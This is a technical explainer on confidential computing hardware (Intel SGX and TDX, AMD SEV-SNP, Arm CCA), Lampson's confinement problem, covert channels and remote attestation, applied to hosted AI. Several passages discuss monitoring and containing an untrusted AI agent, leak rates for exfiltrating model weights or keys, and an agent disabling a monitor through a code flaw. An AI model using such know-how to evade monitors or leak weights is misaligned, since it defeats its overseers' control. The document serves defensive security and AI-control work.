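# Hardware confinement and attestation for hosted AI systems

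## Hosts, guests and the confinement problem

Confidential computing is a family of processor features that let a program run on somebody else's machine while its memory stays unreadable to that machine's operator. Encryption has protected data on disks and networks for decades, but a program generally needs unencrypted data to compute on, and whoever runs the machine can ordinarily read that data in memory. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed processors that reduce this exposure and can also sign a statement of which software they loaded.

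People who work on AI want to use this hardware for several purposes. Some want to hide a model and its users' prompts from a cloud company. Some want to prove to an outsider what a data center is running. Others want to confine an AI system they do not trust, or to protect the tools that monitor it. Chip makers designed the hardware for the first purpose, and it suits the others to varying degrees.

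### One rented machine

Suppose a company has trained a language model and serves it from a machine rented in a cloud provider's data center. Users type prompts into an app, which sends them to the machine and returns the model's answers.

The rented machine runs a hypervisor, software that creates virtual machines and divides the processor and memory among them. The company loads one of these virtual machines, called the guest, with an operating system, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the software that runs the model. The host is the cloud provider and all the software it controls: the hypervisor, the host operating system and the firmware that starts the machine. A standard hypervisor can read the guest's memory because it manages that memory, as Gloria Z (2026) explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A curious administrator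 could use this access to copy the weights or every prompt.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware protects from the host's software. Intel's SGX, the older design, protects a piece of a single application, called an enclave. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the guest's data before sending it to the memory chips. It also signs a report of what it loaded, a process called remote attestation. Bursell points out in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing* that without this report, the customer would have to trust the host's account of what was loaded, when the host is the party the customer set out not to trust.

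The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. On an ordinary rented machine, it includes everything from the processor up through the hypervisor to the guest's own programs. A confidential virtual machine is meant to exclude the provider's layers, but in practice some often remain. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, warns that the cloud provider often supplies the firmware that boots the guest and the virtual security chip used to attest to the later boot stages.

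A threat model states who the attacker is and what the attacker can do. ANSSI distinguishes four attackers: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, somebody with physical access to the server, and the chip's manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. The hardware makers explicitly exclude physical and supply-chain attackers from their security promises. Sales material can suggest otherwise. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats one vendor's statement that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, which is hard to reconcile with the makers' own exclusions. ANSSI also judges the technology not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, although that attacker is supposed to be in scope.

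### Three places to put the AI

In the rented-machine example, the AI runs inside the TEE and the host is the adversary. We call this arrangement the shielded model. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) names the two assets at stake: the weights and the users' inputs. The hardware is supposed to keep the host from reading or altering either one in the guest's memory, but the host can still refuse to run the guest. The user is also exposed to the developer, whose software inside the guest handles every prompt unencrypted.

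An AI agent could act on the host's software if a company gave it administrator rights over its servers, or if it acquired those rights by breaking in. The AI would then be in the same position as the dishonest cloud administrator, and the keys, the logs or the monitor would be worth putting in a TEE. In this arrangement, called the shielded monitor, the hardware keeps the AI from reading the keys and from rewriting the logs or the monitoring code.

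RealmEye works roughly this way, although it looks for a rootkit (malware that hides inside an operating system) rather than an AI. Qu and colleagues place a monitor in the small trusted layer that manages confidential virtual machines in Arm's design, where neither the hypervisor nor the guest can interfere with it. A hostile hypervisor that could predict a scan could warn the intruder to hide its traces, so in one mode the monitor sets its own scan times and hides them from the hypervisor. No such monitor can record activity that never reaches it. Gloria Z points out that the operator of an AI data center can run a fully monitored virtual machine, pass every check on it, and start a second one beside it with no monitoring.

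A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a guest from its host, but containing a dangerous model requires the reverse. The AI is the guest, and the host must be protected from it while confining and inspecting it. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) calls for a host that controls every input and output and can read or alter anything in the model at will, while the model can neither observe nor alter the host. Running the AI inside a TEE would defeat the purpose, because the host could no longer read the model's memory. Attestation is still useful, since anyone about to load a dangerous model will want proof that the machine is the containment system they expect.

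A single deployment can need more than one of these. A developer who rents machines might want to shield its model from the cloud provider and also contain that model for its own protection, and these two aims place opposing requirements on the hardware.

### The protection runs one way

A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the guest from the host but does not by itself confine the guest. It also hides the guest from any monitor that runs on the host.

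It is easy to overlook that software in a TEE can send data out, because the word "isolated" suggests protection in both directions. Gloria Z notes that if the software sends its data to another server, confidentiality is lost without anyone breaking the encryption. *Erebor* (Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, 2025) calls what enclaves offer "one-way isolation". The program inside can pass data to the operating system or the hypervisor through ordinary requests, such as writing a file.

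SGX was the extreme case because an enclave could access all the memory of the application that loaded it, while the application could not access the enclave's. Intel assumed that enclave code was trusted, so SGX did not protect other software from a malicious enclave. Schwarz, Weiser and Gruss (2019), in *Practical Enclave Malware with Intel SGX*, dropped that assumption and built an enclave that took control of its host application. Enclaves could also fetch and decrypt their real code after loading, which hid it from antivirus software.

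Confidential virtual machines are better in this respect. The guest does not share the hypervisor's memory, and the usual virtual machine boundary remains in place. The hypervisor still allocates processor time and carries network traffic, so it can throttle, disconnect or stop the guest. A confidential virtual machine is probably no easier to break out of than an ordinary one, but the hypervisor can no longer see inside it, which makes it much harder to monitor.

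That loss matters because monitoring a guest from outside had been a standard defence. Since 2003, security researchers have used the hypervisor to read a guest's memory and registers from beyond the reach of malware in the guest. Qu and colleagues observe that this method fails on every confidential virtual machine platform, because it needs a trusted hypervisor and the hardware now blocks the hypervisor's access to the guest.

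Anyone who wants containment as well therefore has to add it, usually inside the guest. *Erebor*, for example, adds a sandbox that slowed the tested programs by 4.5% to 13.2%. *Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (2024) addresses a difficult case in which a model's owner supplies secret training code that the people whose data it will process are not allowed to inspect. That code may be designed to leak their data. The confidential virtual machine hides the code from the host, and a sandbox inside the machine restricts where the code can send anything.

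### Lampson's confinement problem

The problem of confining a program is much older than this hardware. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) describes a customer who calls a service owned by someone else and must give it some data to work on. Access controls can stop the service from reading the customer's other files, but they can't stop it from sending its owner the data the customer gave it. Preventing such leaks is the confinement problem. Lampson noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

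The problem carries over almost unchanged to a rented language model, with the user as the customer and the developer as the owner. Zhang and colleagues pose it this way for confidential virtual machines, with the complication that the cloud provider may be helping the developer. The model itself can also take the place of the service, in which case the problem is containment.

Lampson collected examples of leaks and sorted the channels into three kinds:

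- Storage channels use anything that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. A file in the owner's directory is the obvious one. A subtler one uses file locks, where the service opens and closes a file and the owner's program tests whether it is in use.
- Legitimate channels carry information that the system has to produce anyway. His example is the bill. A service could encode a few bits, or a few tens of bits, in the amount it charges.
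- Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all". A service can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from how fast the machine responds.

A served language model has counterparts of all three. It could write a prompt into a debugging log, or encode it in the number of words billed or in the pauses between words.

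A side channel exploits the same physical effects without a willing sender. According to Mickens and colleagues, one reason a guest or hypervisor can pick up traces of the other's activity is that they share caches and branch predictors (circuits that guess which instruction comes next). A side-channel attacker can use only what the victim happens to leak, whereas a covert sender can choose its signal, repeat it and correct errors. So a fix that makes accidental leakage negligible may still leave a workable covert channel.

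Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, but he considered it impractical. His fallback was to require that anything the program calls be either confined too or trusted. The customer has to trust the supervisor, roughly the operating system of Lampson's day, because it cannot be confined. The service can also leak information through the bill and the load on the machine, so the customer specifies in advance what it may put into those channels. The supervisor enforces the specification by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. This can be inefficient, and a more efficient option is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

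There are two reasons to settle for a bound on the leak rate. First, Lampson saw no rigorous way to list every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and nobody can block a channel they haven't identified. Second, noise slows a channel without closing it. If the service has any effect on the machine, a suitable code will get the message through. Suppose the receiver guesses each transmitted bit correctly 51% of the time. The channel's capacity is then about 0.00029 bits per signal. At a thousand signals a second, it carries about 0.29 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in roughly 15 minutes.

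Lampson's scheme includes a trusted supervisor, which confidential computing cannot rely on. The hypervisor is best placed to even out the load on the machine, but for a shielded model it is the adversary. Zhang and colleagues instead put their monitor inside the guest, where it blocks leaks through the content and frequency of the program's calls to the operating system and hypervisor. Their guarantee does not cover timing channels or channels through shared processor circuits.

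### How long a leak takes

Whether a bounded channel is tolerable depends on the size of the secret, because the time to send a secret is its length in bits divided by the rate of the channel. A typical encryption key has 256 bits. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an openly released model, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, that is 6.48 trillion bits, or 810 gigabytes.

| Rate of the channel | 256-bit key | 405 billion weights at 16 bits |
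|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | about 205,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | a quarter of a second | about 205 years |
| 1 million bits per second | under a millisecond | 75 days |
| 1 billion bits per second | under a microsecond | 1 hour 48 minutes |

A defender must keep the total leak below about 205,000 bits per second for the theft of these weights to take at least a year. That looks achievable, which is why Gloria Z can treat a network cable's bandwidth as a physical limit on theft. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each would cut the times by a factor of four, which makes little difference at the slowest leak rates. Protecting the key for the same year would require keeping the leak below one bit every 34 hours.

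A bandwidth limit protects the shielded model's weights only from people who do not already have the encrypted copy. This is a major limitation because the host often stores that copy on its own disks. An attacker who has the file needs to send only the 256-bit decryption key through a covert channel, rather than 810 gigabytes of weights.

### Kinds of evidence

When ANSSI published its paper in October 2025, none of the main confidential computing platforms had gone through Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products. Trust in them rested on the makers' documentation and on the work of researchers who look for flaws, which support different kinds of claims.

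A maker's specification is authoritative about which attackers the maker excludes, but its other claims are promises. Analysts of attestation protocols can prove that a signed report means what its reader thinks it means, or find a case where it does not. Their proofs apply to a model of the protocol, which a chip with faulty firmware may not match. Performance measurements show how much overhead protection adds for particular software on particular hardware, but not whether the protection works.

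A design proposal shows that a system can be built, under a threat model its designers chose. The strength of the evidence also depends on the prototype. Qu and colleagues tested RealmEye on Arm's software simulator, while Zhang and colleagues used a real Intel server but left out the accelerator chips on which most large models run.

A successful attack experiment is the strongest evidence against a security claim, because it refutes the claim for the configuration attacked. A lack of published attacks is much weaker evidence for the claim, especially for new hardware that few people have examined. Inspections of deployed systems can reveal what a company runs, including mistakes that appear in no specification, but the findings start to go out of date with the next software update.

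## How processors keep a virtual machine's memory from its host

The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory chips, but the data is unencrypted inside the processor. To protect it there, the processor also needs rules about which software may access which memory, and the makers' designs differ mostly in those rules.

### One write from core to memory chip

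When a user's prompt arrives at the rented machine, the program that runs the model writes it to memory. The write goes through four stages.

1. The program writes to a virtual address. Page tables kept by the guest's operating system translate this into a guest physical address, which is a location in the memory the guest believes it has. A second set of tables translates that into a system physical address, the real location. On an ordinary machine, the hypervisor controls the second set.
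2. The prompt lands in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, where it stays unencrypted.
3. When the cache needs the space, it sends the data out in a 64-byte unit called a cache line. An encryption engine at the memory controller encrypts the line on its way out.
4. The encrypted line crosses the memory bus, the wiring between the processor and the memory chips.

Neither the guest nor the hypervisor handles the encryption key. *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (Intel, 2026) describes a key table inside the processor that software cannot read. Each key has a number, the KeyID, in the upper bits of the physical address, which the encryption engine uses to select the key. Ordinary software cannot form an address that contains a confidential guest's KeyID. AMD's processors generate random keys for each new guest and store them in the memory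 controllers.

A guest also needs some memory that the host can read, because network and disk traffic passes through the host. One bit in the guest's address marks each page (a 4-kilobyte unit of memory) as private or shared. The guest's key protects only private pages, so the guest has to encrypt its own network traffic and disks.

The hypervisor still has a record of which physical pages the guest occupies, because it allocated them. If it reads a private page, it gets ciphertext on older AMD processors and a fixed, meaningless pattern under Intel TDX. Encryption does not hide memory activity. *Memory Encryption Engine* (Gueron, 2016), a set of slides on the first SGX's encryption hardware, notes that the engine does not conceal when the processor writes data or to which physical address.

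### Why equal values give equal ciphertexts

AES, the standard cipher in these engines, encrypts 16 bytes at a time. Used alone with one key, it would turn every block of 16 zero bytes into the same ciphertext, and anyone reading memory could see which blocks matched. The XTS mode of AES prevents this by mixing in the address. The engine computes a number T, called the tweak, from the block's physical address. It combines T with the data before and after encryption:

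C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is the plaintext, C is the ciphertext, and E is the AES cipher under the guest's key. ⊕ is XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Intel's engine makes the tweak by encrypting the physical address with a second key. AMD's processors use the same XOR-encrypt-XOR construction and, since the second EPYC generation, add a random value chosen at each boot.

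A toy version with numbers from 0 to 15 shows what happens. Let the cipher be E(x) = 7x + 3, keeping only the remainder after division by 16. Let the tweak be 5 at address A and 9 at address B. To write 0 at A, the engine computes 0 ⊕ 5 = 5, then E(5) = 6, then 6 ⊕ 5 = 3. Four writes give these results:

| Write | Address | Value | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0 | 3 |
| Second | A | 1 | 10 |
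| Third | A | 0 | 3 |
| Fourth | B | 0 | 11 |

The zero at B looks different from the zero at A, as intended. The two zeros at A look the same because the key, address and value are the only inputs, and none has changed. Real AES has far more possible blocks than this toy, but its output repeats for the same reason.

Someone who can read the ciphertext repeatedly can therefore tell when a value returns, without learning the key. *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Effects of Ciphertext Visibility under AMD SEV* (AMD, 2022) gives the example of an attacker who knows that a guest stored 0 at some location and remembers the ciphertext. If that ciphertext appears there again, the value is 0 again. A secret's alignment can make it easier to guess. If an 8-byte secret straddles two blocks, the first block may hold only one byte of it. That block then has only 256 possible ciphertexts if the rest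 of its contents stay constant.

AMD's most serious example is a routine for computing digital signatures. It goes through a secret key bit by bit and either swaps two values in memory or leaves them in place, depending on the bit. Programmers had already made the routine take the same time either way, but someone watching the ciphertext can see whether the two locations changed and may be able to infer the key. AMD advises writing the result to a new location each time. Padding each block with a counter or random number also works, but uses more memory. Adding a random value only once does not help for long, because later writes can still repeat.

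A guest typically loads model weights once and then only reads them, so this kind of observer has little to compare. Small values that a program keeps rewriting in place are more exposed.

### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Secrecy means an outsider cannot read the data. Integrity means the guest will detect it if an outsider changes the data. Freshness means a read returns the latest value written.

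Encrypting a guest's memory doesn't stop the host from changing it. Suppose a monitor stores a note that an AI agent's access to a database has been revoked. A host that cannot decrypt the note can still overwrite it with junk, which the guest will decrypt into different junk and may act on. To catch this, the processor can store a message authentication code (MAC) beside each line of memory. A MAC is a short tag computed from the data with a secret key, and an attacker without the key can only guess the right tag for altered data.

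The tag does not stop a replay. If the host saved the line and its tag before the monitor revoked access, it can put both back. The old tag matches the old data, so the check passes and the agent regains its access.

A processor can use two methods to stop an attacker from replaying old memory contents. It can keep a record of the latest version that the attacker cannot roll back, as Intel's original SGX did. Or it can restrict what the host's software may do to the guest's memory, so that the software either cannot write there or cannot write anything the guest will accept. Current designs for whole virtual machines rely on such restrictions, so they do not stop a replay by someone who can write to the memory chips without going through that software.

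### The counter tree in the first SGX

SGX sets aside a range of physical memory for enclaves. The processor blocks outside access to that range and checks that each enclave touches only its own pages. All enclaves share one encryption key, so these checks, rather than the encryption, separate one enclave from another.

Intel designed the first version to withstand tampering with the memory chips as well. *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors* (Gueron, 2016) places the security boundary at the processor package and treats everything outside it as exposed.

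The engine gives each line of memory a counter, which goes up with every write. It uses the counter to compute both the encryption and the tag, so an old copy of the line no longer matches once the counter has changed. The counters take up too much space to keep on the chip, so they sit in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore their old values along with the old data. The engine therefore protects each group of eight counters with another counter, each group of eight of those with another, and so on up to a top level stored inside the processor. To replay one line undetected, an attacker would have to restore the old value of every counter above it, including one that never leaves the chip.

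Large memories are a problem for this design because the tree needs many levels. One tebibyte (TiB) of memory is 2^40 bytes, or 2^34 lines of 64 bytes. Each level of the tree divides the number of counters by eight, or 2^3. Eleven levels reduce 2^34 to two, so reaching a single counter takes twelve. A processor could use fewer levels by keeping more counters on the chip, but stopping after eight would require storing 1,024 there.

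Checking one line can require a memory read at every level of the tree, unless the cache already holds a verified counter from partway up. If eight counters fill a 64-byte line, a tree over 1 TiB also takes up about 146 GiB, a seventh of the memory it protects, not counting the tags on the data itself.

Intel dropped the integrity tree when it brought SGX to servers with several processors. Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* that customers had started to put whole applications inside enclaves, which needed far more protected memory than Intel had first assumed. Removing the tree reduced the slowdown to a small encryption delay on each memory operation. They describe the choice as a trade-off between security and performance. In their comparison, the server version no longer protects against tampering or replay by an attacker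 with physical access.

Without the tree, Intel also had to block software attacks that use aliasing, a memory configuration in which two addresses lead to the same physical location. A hostile host could set up an alias outside the protected range and use it to change an enclave's memory. The server version uses one of the spare bits that memory modules hold for error correction to mark each line as written by an enclave or by other software. If an enclave reads a line that other software wrote, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The bit cannot reveal aliases when both addresses lie inside the protected range, so trusted firmware checks for those when the machine starts.

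### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD added its protections in stages. SEV (2016) encrypted guest memory. SEV-ES (2017) also encrypted the processor's registers whenever a guest handed control back to the hypervisor. AMD designed both for a well-meaning operator whose hypervisor might have bugs. In its SEV-SNP white paper, AMD (2020) instead treats the hypervisor as hostile. SEV-SNP adds the rule that a guest reading a private page must get either the value it last wrote or an error.

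The processor enforces most of this rule with the reverse map table. Ordinary page tables map a guest's addresses to physical pages. The reverse map table has one entry per physical page, about 268 million for 1 TiB, which records the page's owner and the guest address where it belongs. The processor checks this entry at the end of an address translation and blocks the hypervisor from writing to a guest's page. This prevents the hypervisor from overwriting the page with junk or replaying old data.

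The processor does not apply this check when the hypervisor reads memory, because AMD reasoned that encryption already protected the contents. A hypervisor on these processors can therefore collect ciphertext.

The table alone does not stop the hypervisor from switching a guest address to a different physical page. Suppose a guest has data in physical page X. The hypervisor could assign page Y to the guest at the same address and change the translation tables to point there, so that the guest's recent writes seem to disappear. SEV-SNP therefore requires the guest to accept every new page with a special instruction before using it, a step AMD calls validation. Page Y starts out unvalidated, so the guest's next access raises an exception. Because the guest has already validated that address, it can detect the switch and shut itself down. This works only if the guest never validates the same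 address twice, so AMD suggests that a guest validate all its memory at boot and refuse later validation requests.

Some tasks need a component that neither the host nor the guest controls. On AMD machines this is the platform security processor, a separate small processor on the same chip that runs firmware signed by AMD. *FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes it as the root of trust on AMD machines: it starts before the main cores, sets up the reverse map table and carries out the sensitive steps in creating and destroying guests. It also produces signed attestation reports. When the hypervisor moves a guest's page to disk, the security processor keeps an authentication tag and the page's guest address, and checks both when the page comes back.

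A hostile hypervisor can also mislead a guest without touching its memory. Operating systems query the processor for its features, and hypervisors normally intercept these queries. AMD gives the example of a hypervisor that understates the size of a storage area, so the guest reserves too little space and the processor writes past the end of the area. SEV-SNP can have the security processor check the hypervisor's responses. It can also restrict the interrupts that a hypervisor sends into a guest, since an operating system may behave unpredictably if an interrupt arrives when real hardware would never produce one. The guest must opt in to both protections.

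Another option divides a guest into four privilege levels, from 0 (the highest) to 3. Software at level 0 can decide which pages the lower levels may read, write or execute. AMD proposes running a small security layer at level 0 and an ordinary operating system at level 3. This would suit the shielded monitor, because neither the host nor an AI agent with full administrator rights over the operating system at level 3 could change a monitor at level 0.

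AMD later added a hardware feature, ciphertext hiding, to stop the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's ciphertext. AMD's *SNPeek* security bulletin lists it among the features introduced on Zen 5 processors. Kalra's *Add SEV-SNP CipherTextHiding feature support*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, says the host reads a constant value instead of the ciphertext when the feature is enabled. *KVM SEV-SNP CipherText Hiding support for 6.18* (2025), the request to merge this support into Linux's hypervisor, describes the feature as opt-in and says it covers only reads by the processor. Equipment attached to the memory bus would still pick up the ciphertext.

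### Intel TDX

Intel gives the trusted role to the TDX module, a program that Intel writes and signs and that runs on the main processor. The module runs in a processor mode reserved for it and the guests it manages. A loader checks the signature and places the module in a range of memory that no other software or device can access. Intel distributes the module unencrypted, so outsiders can examine it.

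The hypervisor can no longer start or resume a confidential guest directly. It has to send a request to the module, which carries it out if the rules allow it. When the guest stops running, the module saves the contents of the processor's registers in encrypted memory, then clears the registers before the hypervisor regains control.

Each guest has two sets of translation tables instead of the usual one. The hypervisor manages the tables for shared memory. The module manages the secure page tables, which cover private memory, and encrypts them with the guest's own key. The hypervisor can request that the module add or remove a page, but it cannot edit these tables. The module also keeps a record of every physical page, similar in purpose to AMD's reverse map table, so that no page can belong to two guests or appear at two addresses within the same guest. According to Intel's white paper on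 TDX, the processor also blocks a guest from running code from shared memory, where the host could rewrite it.

Reads and writes work differently than in AMD's design. The hardware stores an ownership bit with every line of memory. A write by a confidential guest sets the bit to 1, and a write by the host clears it to 0. If the host reads a line whose bit is 1, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the data. The host can overwrite a whole line, but the guest's next read of that line finds the bit at 0 and returns an error. The host cannot replay old data through software because it can neither copy the ciphertext nor write data that the hardware accepts as the guest's.

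Intel calls this arrangement logical integrity. Some of its processors also offer cryptographic integrity, which adds a message authentication code (MAC), or tag, to each line of memory. Intel's 2026 paper gives the tag's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. At 28 bits, random tampering has about a 1 in 268 million chance of passing the check. The tag covers the ciphertext, the tweak and the ownership bit, so the check also detects a line moved from one address to another. Cryptographic integrity also protects better against attacks such as Rowhammer, in which software flips bits by accessing neighbouring memory very rapidly. The tags take up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable.

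Neither mode has a counter, so neither detects a physical replay. An old line put back with its old tag passes the check.

A buyer needs to know whether a machine uses logical integrity mode or cryptographic mode. Intel's white paper says TDX helps against physical attackers who modify or relocate memory contents, but that paper describes the version with the MAC. The 2026 paper lists partial protection against physical tampering in cryptographic mode and none in logical integrity mode.

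### Arm CCA

Arm designs processors for other companies to build, so its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) is a specification for chips from many manufacturers. Schlüter and colleagues say that commercial clouds offer TDX and SEV-SNP and that CCA is close to deployment.

Arm calls a confidential virtual machine a realm. The processor divides physical memory among four worlds: one for the hypervisor and ordinary software, one for Arm's older kind of trusted application, one for realms, and one for the most privileged firmware. A granule protection table records which world each page belongs to. The processor checks this table on reads as well as writes, so a hypervisor that tries to read a realm's page gets a fault instead of ciphertext.

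The Realm Management Monitor, a small piece of trusted software, separates realms from one another, which the table does not do. It controls every realm's translation tables. The hypervisor decides how much memory a realm gets and when it runs, but it must go through the monitor to make the changes. The monitor's role resembles that of Intel's TDX module, and Qu and colleagues placed their rootkit detector in this layer.

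### What each design claims to stop

The claims below concern private memory and a host that attacks through software.

| Host's action | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Host gets ciphertext, or a constant with ciphertext hiding | Host gets a fixed pattern | Processor blocks the read |
| Write | Processor blocks the write | Write can succeed, but the guest gets an error when it reads the line | Processor blocks the write |
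| Remap a page | Reverse map table and the guest's own validation expose the change | TDX module controls the private tables | Realm monitor controls the tables |
| Replay old contents | Processor blocks the write | Host cannot copy the ciphertext, and the ownership bit exposes its write | Processor blocks the write |

All three makers claim to protect secrecy, integrity and freshness against the host's software. SEV-SNP leaves more of the work to the guest, which must track the pages it has validated.

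### What the makers exclude

AMD and Intel are fairly specific about the attacks they do not promise to stop.

- Physical attacks on a running machine are largely out of scope. Both makers claim protection against a cold boot attack, in which someone removes the memory chips and reads them elsewhere. AMD excludes attacks on the memory bus while the guest runs. Intel excludes physical replay and promises secrecy only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once.
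- AMD's hardware does not specifically prevent cache side channels, and the company tells programmers to write sensitive code so that it does not leak. SEV-SNP also does not prevent fingerprinting, in which the host works out what software a guest runs from its memory accesses and performance counters.
- Neither maker promises that a guest will run.
- AMD counts the guest's own software as trusted and makes the guest responsible for protecting its network and disk traffic.

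Intel TDX allows only one version of a memory line in the cache at a time, which stops a host from using a second address to interfere with the guest. Intel acknowledges that the same rule can give the host a more precise side channel, one that reveals which individual cache lines the guest uses. Intel again relies on software to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets.

AMD justified leaving out fingerprinting by arguing that a customer's data is usually more sensitive than the identity of its software. That is reasonable for a database, but a company running an unreleased model might care a good deal about what the host can infer from the model's memory accesses.

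These protections do not cover denial of service against the guest, which helps anyone trying to contain an AI. AMD guarantees that the hypervisor can always regain control of the processor and terminate a guest without its consent, and Intel likewise gives guests no power to deny service to the hypervisor.

These boundaries also affect how a manufacturer responds when somebody finds a leak. After researchers demonstrated several side channels, AMD classed all of them as known and out of scope in its *SNPeek* bulletin. It pointed to the Zen 5 features that address some of them and otherwise repeated its advice to programmers. Customers with older processors still have these leaks, but AMD had not promised to prevent them.

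### What a specification can show

AMD's SEV-SNP white paper opens with a notice that each description "must be interpreted as a goal that AMD strived to achieve". Intel warns that its products may contain defects that make them deviate from their published specifications. These notices are partly legal caution, but they are accurate. A specification describes the intended design and lets readers check whether it makes sense. For example, the replay argument for TDX makes sense as designed, because a host that cannot copy ciphertext or forge the ownership bit has nothing to replay.

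A particular chip may not follow the design. The reverse map table protects a guest only if the security processor's first entries reach memory intact, and Schlüter and colleagues found that firmware AMD treats as untrusted could divert them. They also found that the chip routed memory requests differently from what AMD's documentation led them to expect, which a reader could not have learned from the white paper.

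A customer also cannot learn from a specification how a cloud provider has set up a given machine. Ciphertext hiding, AMD's interrupt restrictions and Intel's cryptographic integrity are all optional, so two machines sold under the same name can give a guest noticeably different protection. A customer who relies on one of these options needs evidence from the machine itself that the option is on.

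## What remote attestation proves and what it leaves open

In remote attestation, a distant party checks a machine's signed report before trusting the machine with a secret. The party can confirm that an optional protection is on if the report has a field for it.

### One attestation, step by step

The company in the rented-machine example stores its model's weights in encrypted form on the cloud provider's disks. It wants to send the decryption key only to a confidential virtual machine that has loaded the company's inference server, the software that runs the model. A key server in the company's office controls the release of the key.

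RFC 9334 (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) names the roles in remote attestation. It sets out the remote attestation architecture (RATS) of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards. The guest is the attester, which produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. The company's key server fills both of these roles here, although a separate service could do the checking. The chip maker is an endorser because it certifies the keys that sign reports. The reference value provider supplies the expected hashes. In this case that is the company, since it built the software.

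1. The hardware measures the guest. As the host loads the virtual machine, the hardware hashes its starting memory. Each boot stage can then hash the next one and add it to a register by the rule M_new = H(M_old ∥ H(component)), where H is the hash function and ∥ joins two values end to end. Software can extend the register but cannot set it, so the final value depends on every component and on their order.
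2. The key server sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
3. The guest requests a report. It generates a new public key and private key, then supplies a hash of the nonce and the public key. The hardware copies this hash into a field called report data and adds the measurement, the firmware versions and some settings.
4. The hardware signs the report. AMD's security processor derives the signing key from the chip's own secrets and the firmware version. On Intel machines, a special enclave holds the key.
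5. The key server follows the certificates. The chip maker has issued a certificate for the signing key, and a chain of further certificates leads up to the maker's root certificate. The key server already has a copy of the root.
6. The key server compares the report with its policy. The nonce must be the one it sent, the measurement must match the expected hash, and the firmware must be recent enough.
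7. If every check passes, the key server encrypts the decryption key with the guest's public key. It sends the result through the host, which cannot read it.

Without the nonce, a host could save a report from a correctly configured guest, load different software, and replay the saved report. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a protocol for attesting client applications, therefore requires the verifier to accept only evidence produced in response to the current request.

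The firmware check matters because chip makers fix flaws through updates that the host installs, and a host that wanted to exploit an old flaw could skip the update. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware version, so old firmware should not be able to sign as the new version.

The host can start modified software despite attestation, but that software produces a different hash, so the key server withholds the key and the weights stay encrypted. The company can also refuse later requests, but it cannot take back a key that a guest already holds.

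### What follows from a valid report

Suppose the key server holds a report from the inference server, and the report has passed every check. The table sorts ten statements by whether they follow from that report. The sorting is valid only if the hardware works as specified and nobody has stolen a signing key, since a thief could use the key to forge the whole report.

| Statement | Follows? | Reason |
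|---|---|---|
| A key that the maker certified signed the report | Yes | The certificates lead to the maker's root |
| The hardware recorded this hash at launch | Yes | The signature covers the hash |
| The machine reported this firmware version | Yes | The signature covers the version |
| The hardware signed after the verifier sent its nonce | Yes | Nobody could have predicted the nonce |
| The guest supplied the report data | Yes | The hardware copies the guest's value without interpreting it |
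| The code is harmless | No | A hash identifies code, not its behavior |
| The running state is unchanged | No | The hash dates from launch |
| No second virtual machine exists | No | The report covers one guest |
| The machine is in a given building | No | The report has no evidence of location |
| The connection ends at this machine | No | Anyone can forward a report |

The company can learn a good deal from a matching hash because it knows its own software, but a user of its chat app learns less. Gloria Z notes that proof of unaltered code could guarantee either privacy or the retention of all the user's data, depending on what the code does. Someone has to review the source, and users need a way to confirm that the reviewed source produces the measured hash.

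Familiar code can also send data elsewhere. In Gloria Z's example, a user runs an OpenClaw bot in an AWS Nitro Enclave, Amazon's kind of TEE, and correctly confirms through attestation that the enclave loaded exactly the intended software. But the bot relies on Anthropic's Claude model, which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic still receives the prompts.

An attacker who takes over the inference server through a bug does not change its launch hash, so a new report may not reveal the takeover. Likewise, a report can show that the shielded monitor's code loaded correctly, but an AI agent might have disabled the monitor an hour later through a flaw in that code. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) caution in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* against treating an agent's attestation as proof that anyone can control it. Control also depends on the agent's permissions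 and on whether somebody can intervene.

### Settings that the hash misses

The hash covers only what the hardware or an earlier boot stage measured. Suppose the inference server reads a settings file at startup that determines whether it saves users' prompts for debugging. An environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program, gives the address where the server sends those records. If the host supplies the file and the variable after the measurement, it can turn on saving and direct the records to its own machine without changing the hash.

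Anything the guest loads later, including plug-ins, updates and the model itself, raises the same problem. Developers can address this by putting the settings inside the measured software. They can also include the expected hash of each later file in the measured code, which then refuses any other file. Alternatively, the guest can add each file's hash to a measurement register before using the file, and the verifier then decides which values to accept. All of these methods make changes more laborious, because somebody must approve a new hash for each new setting or file.

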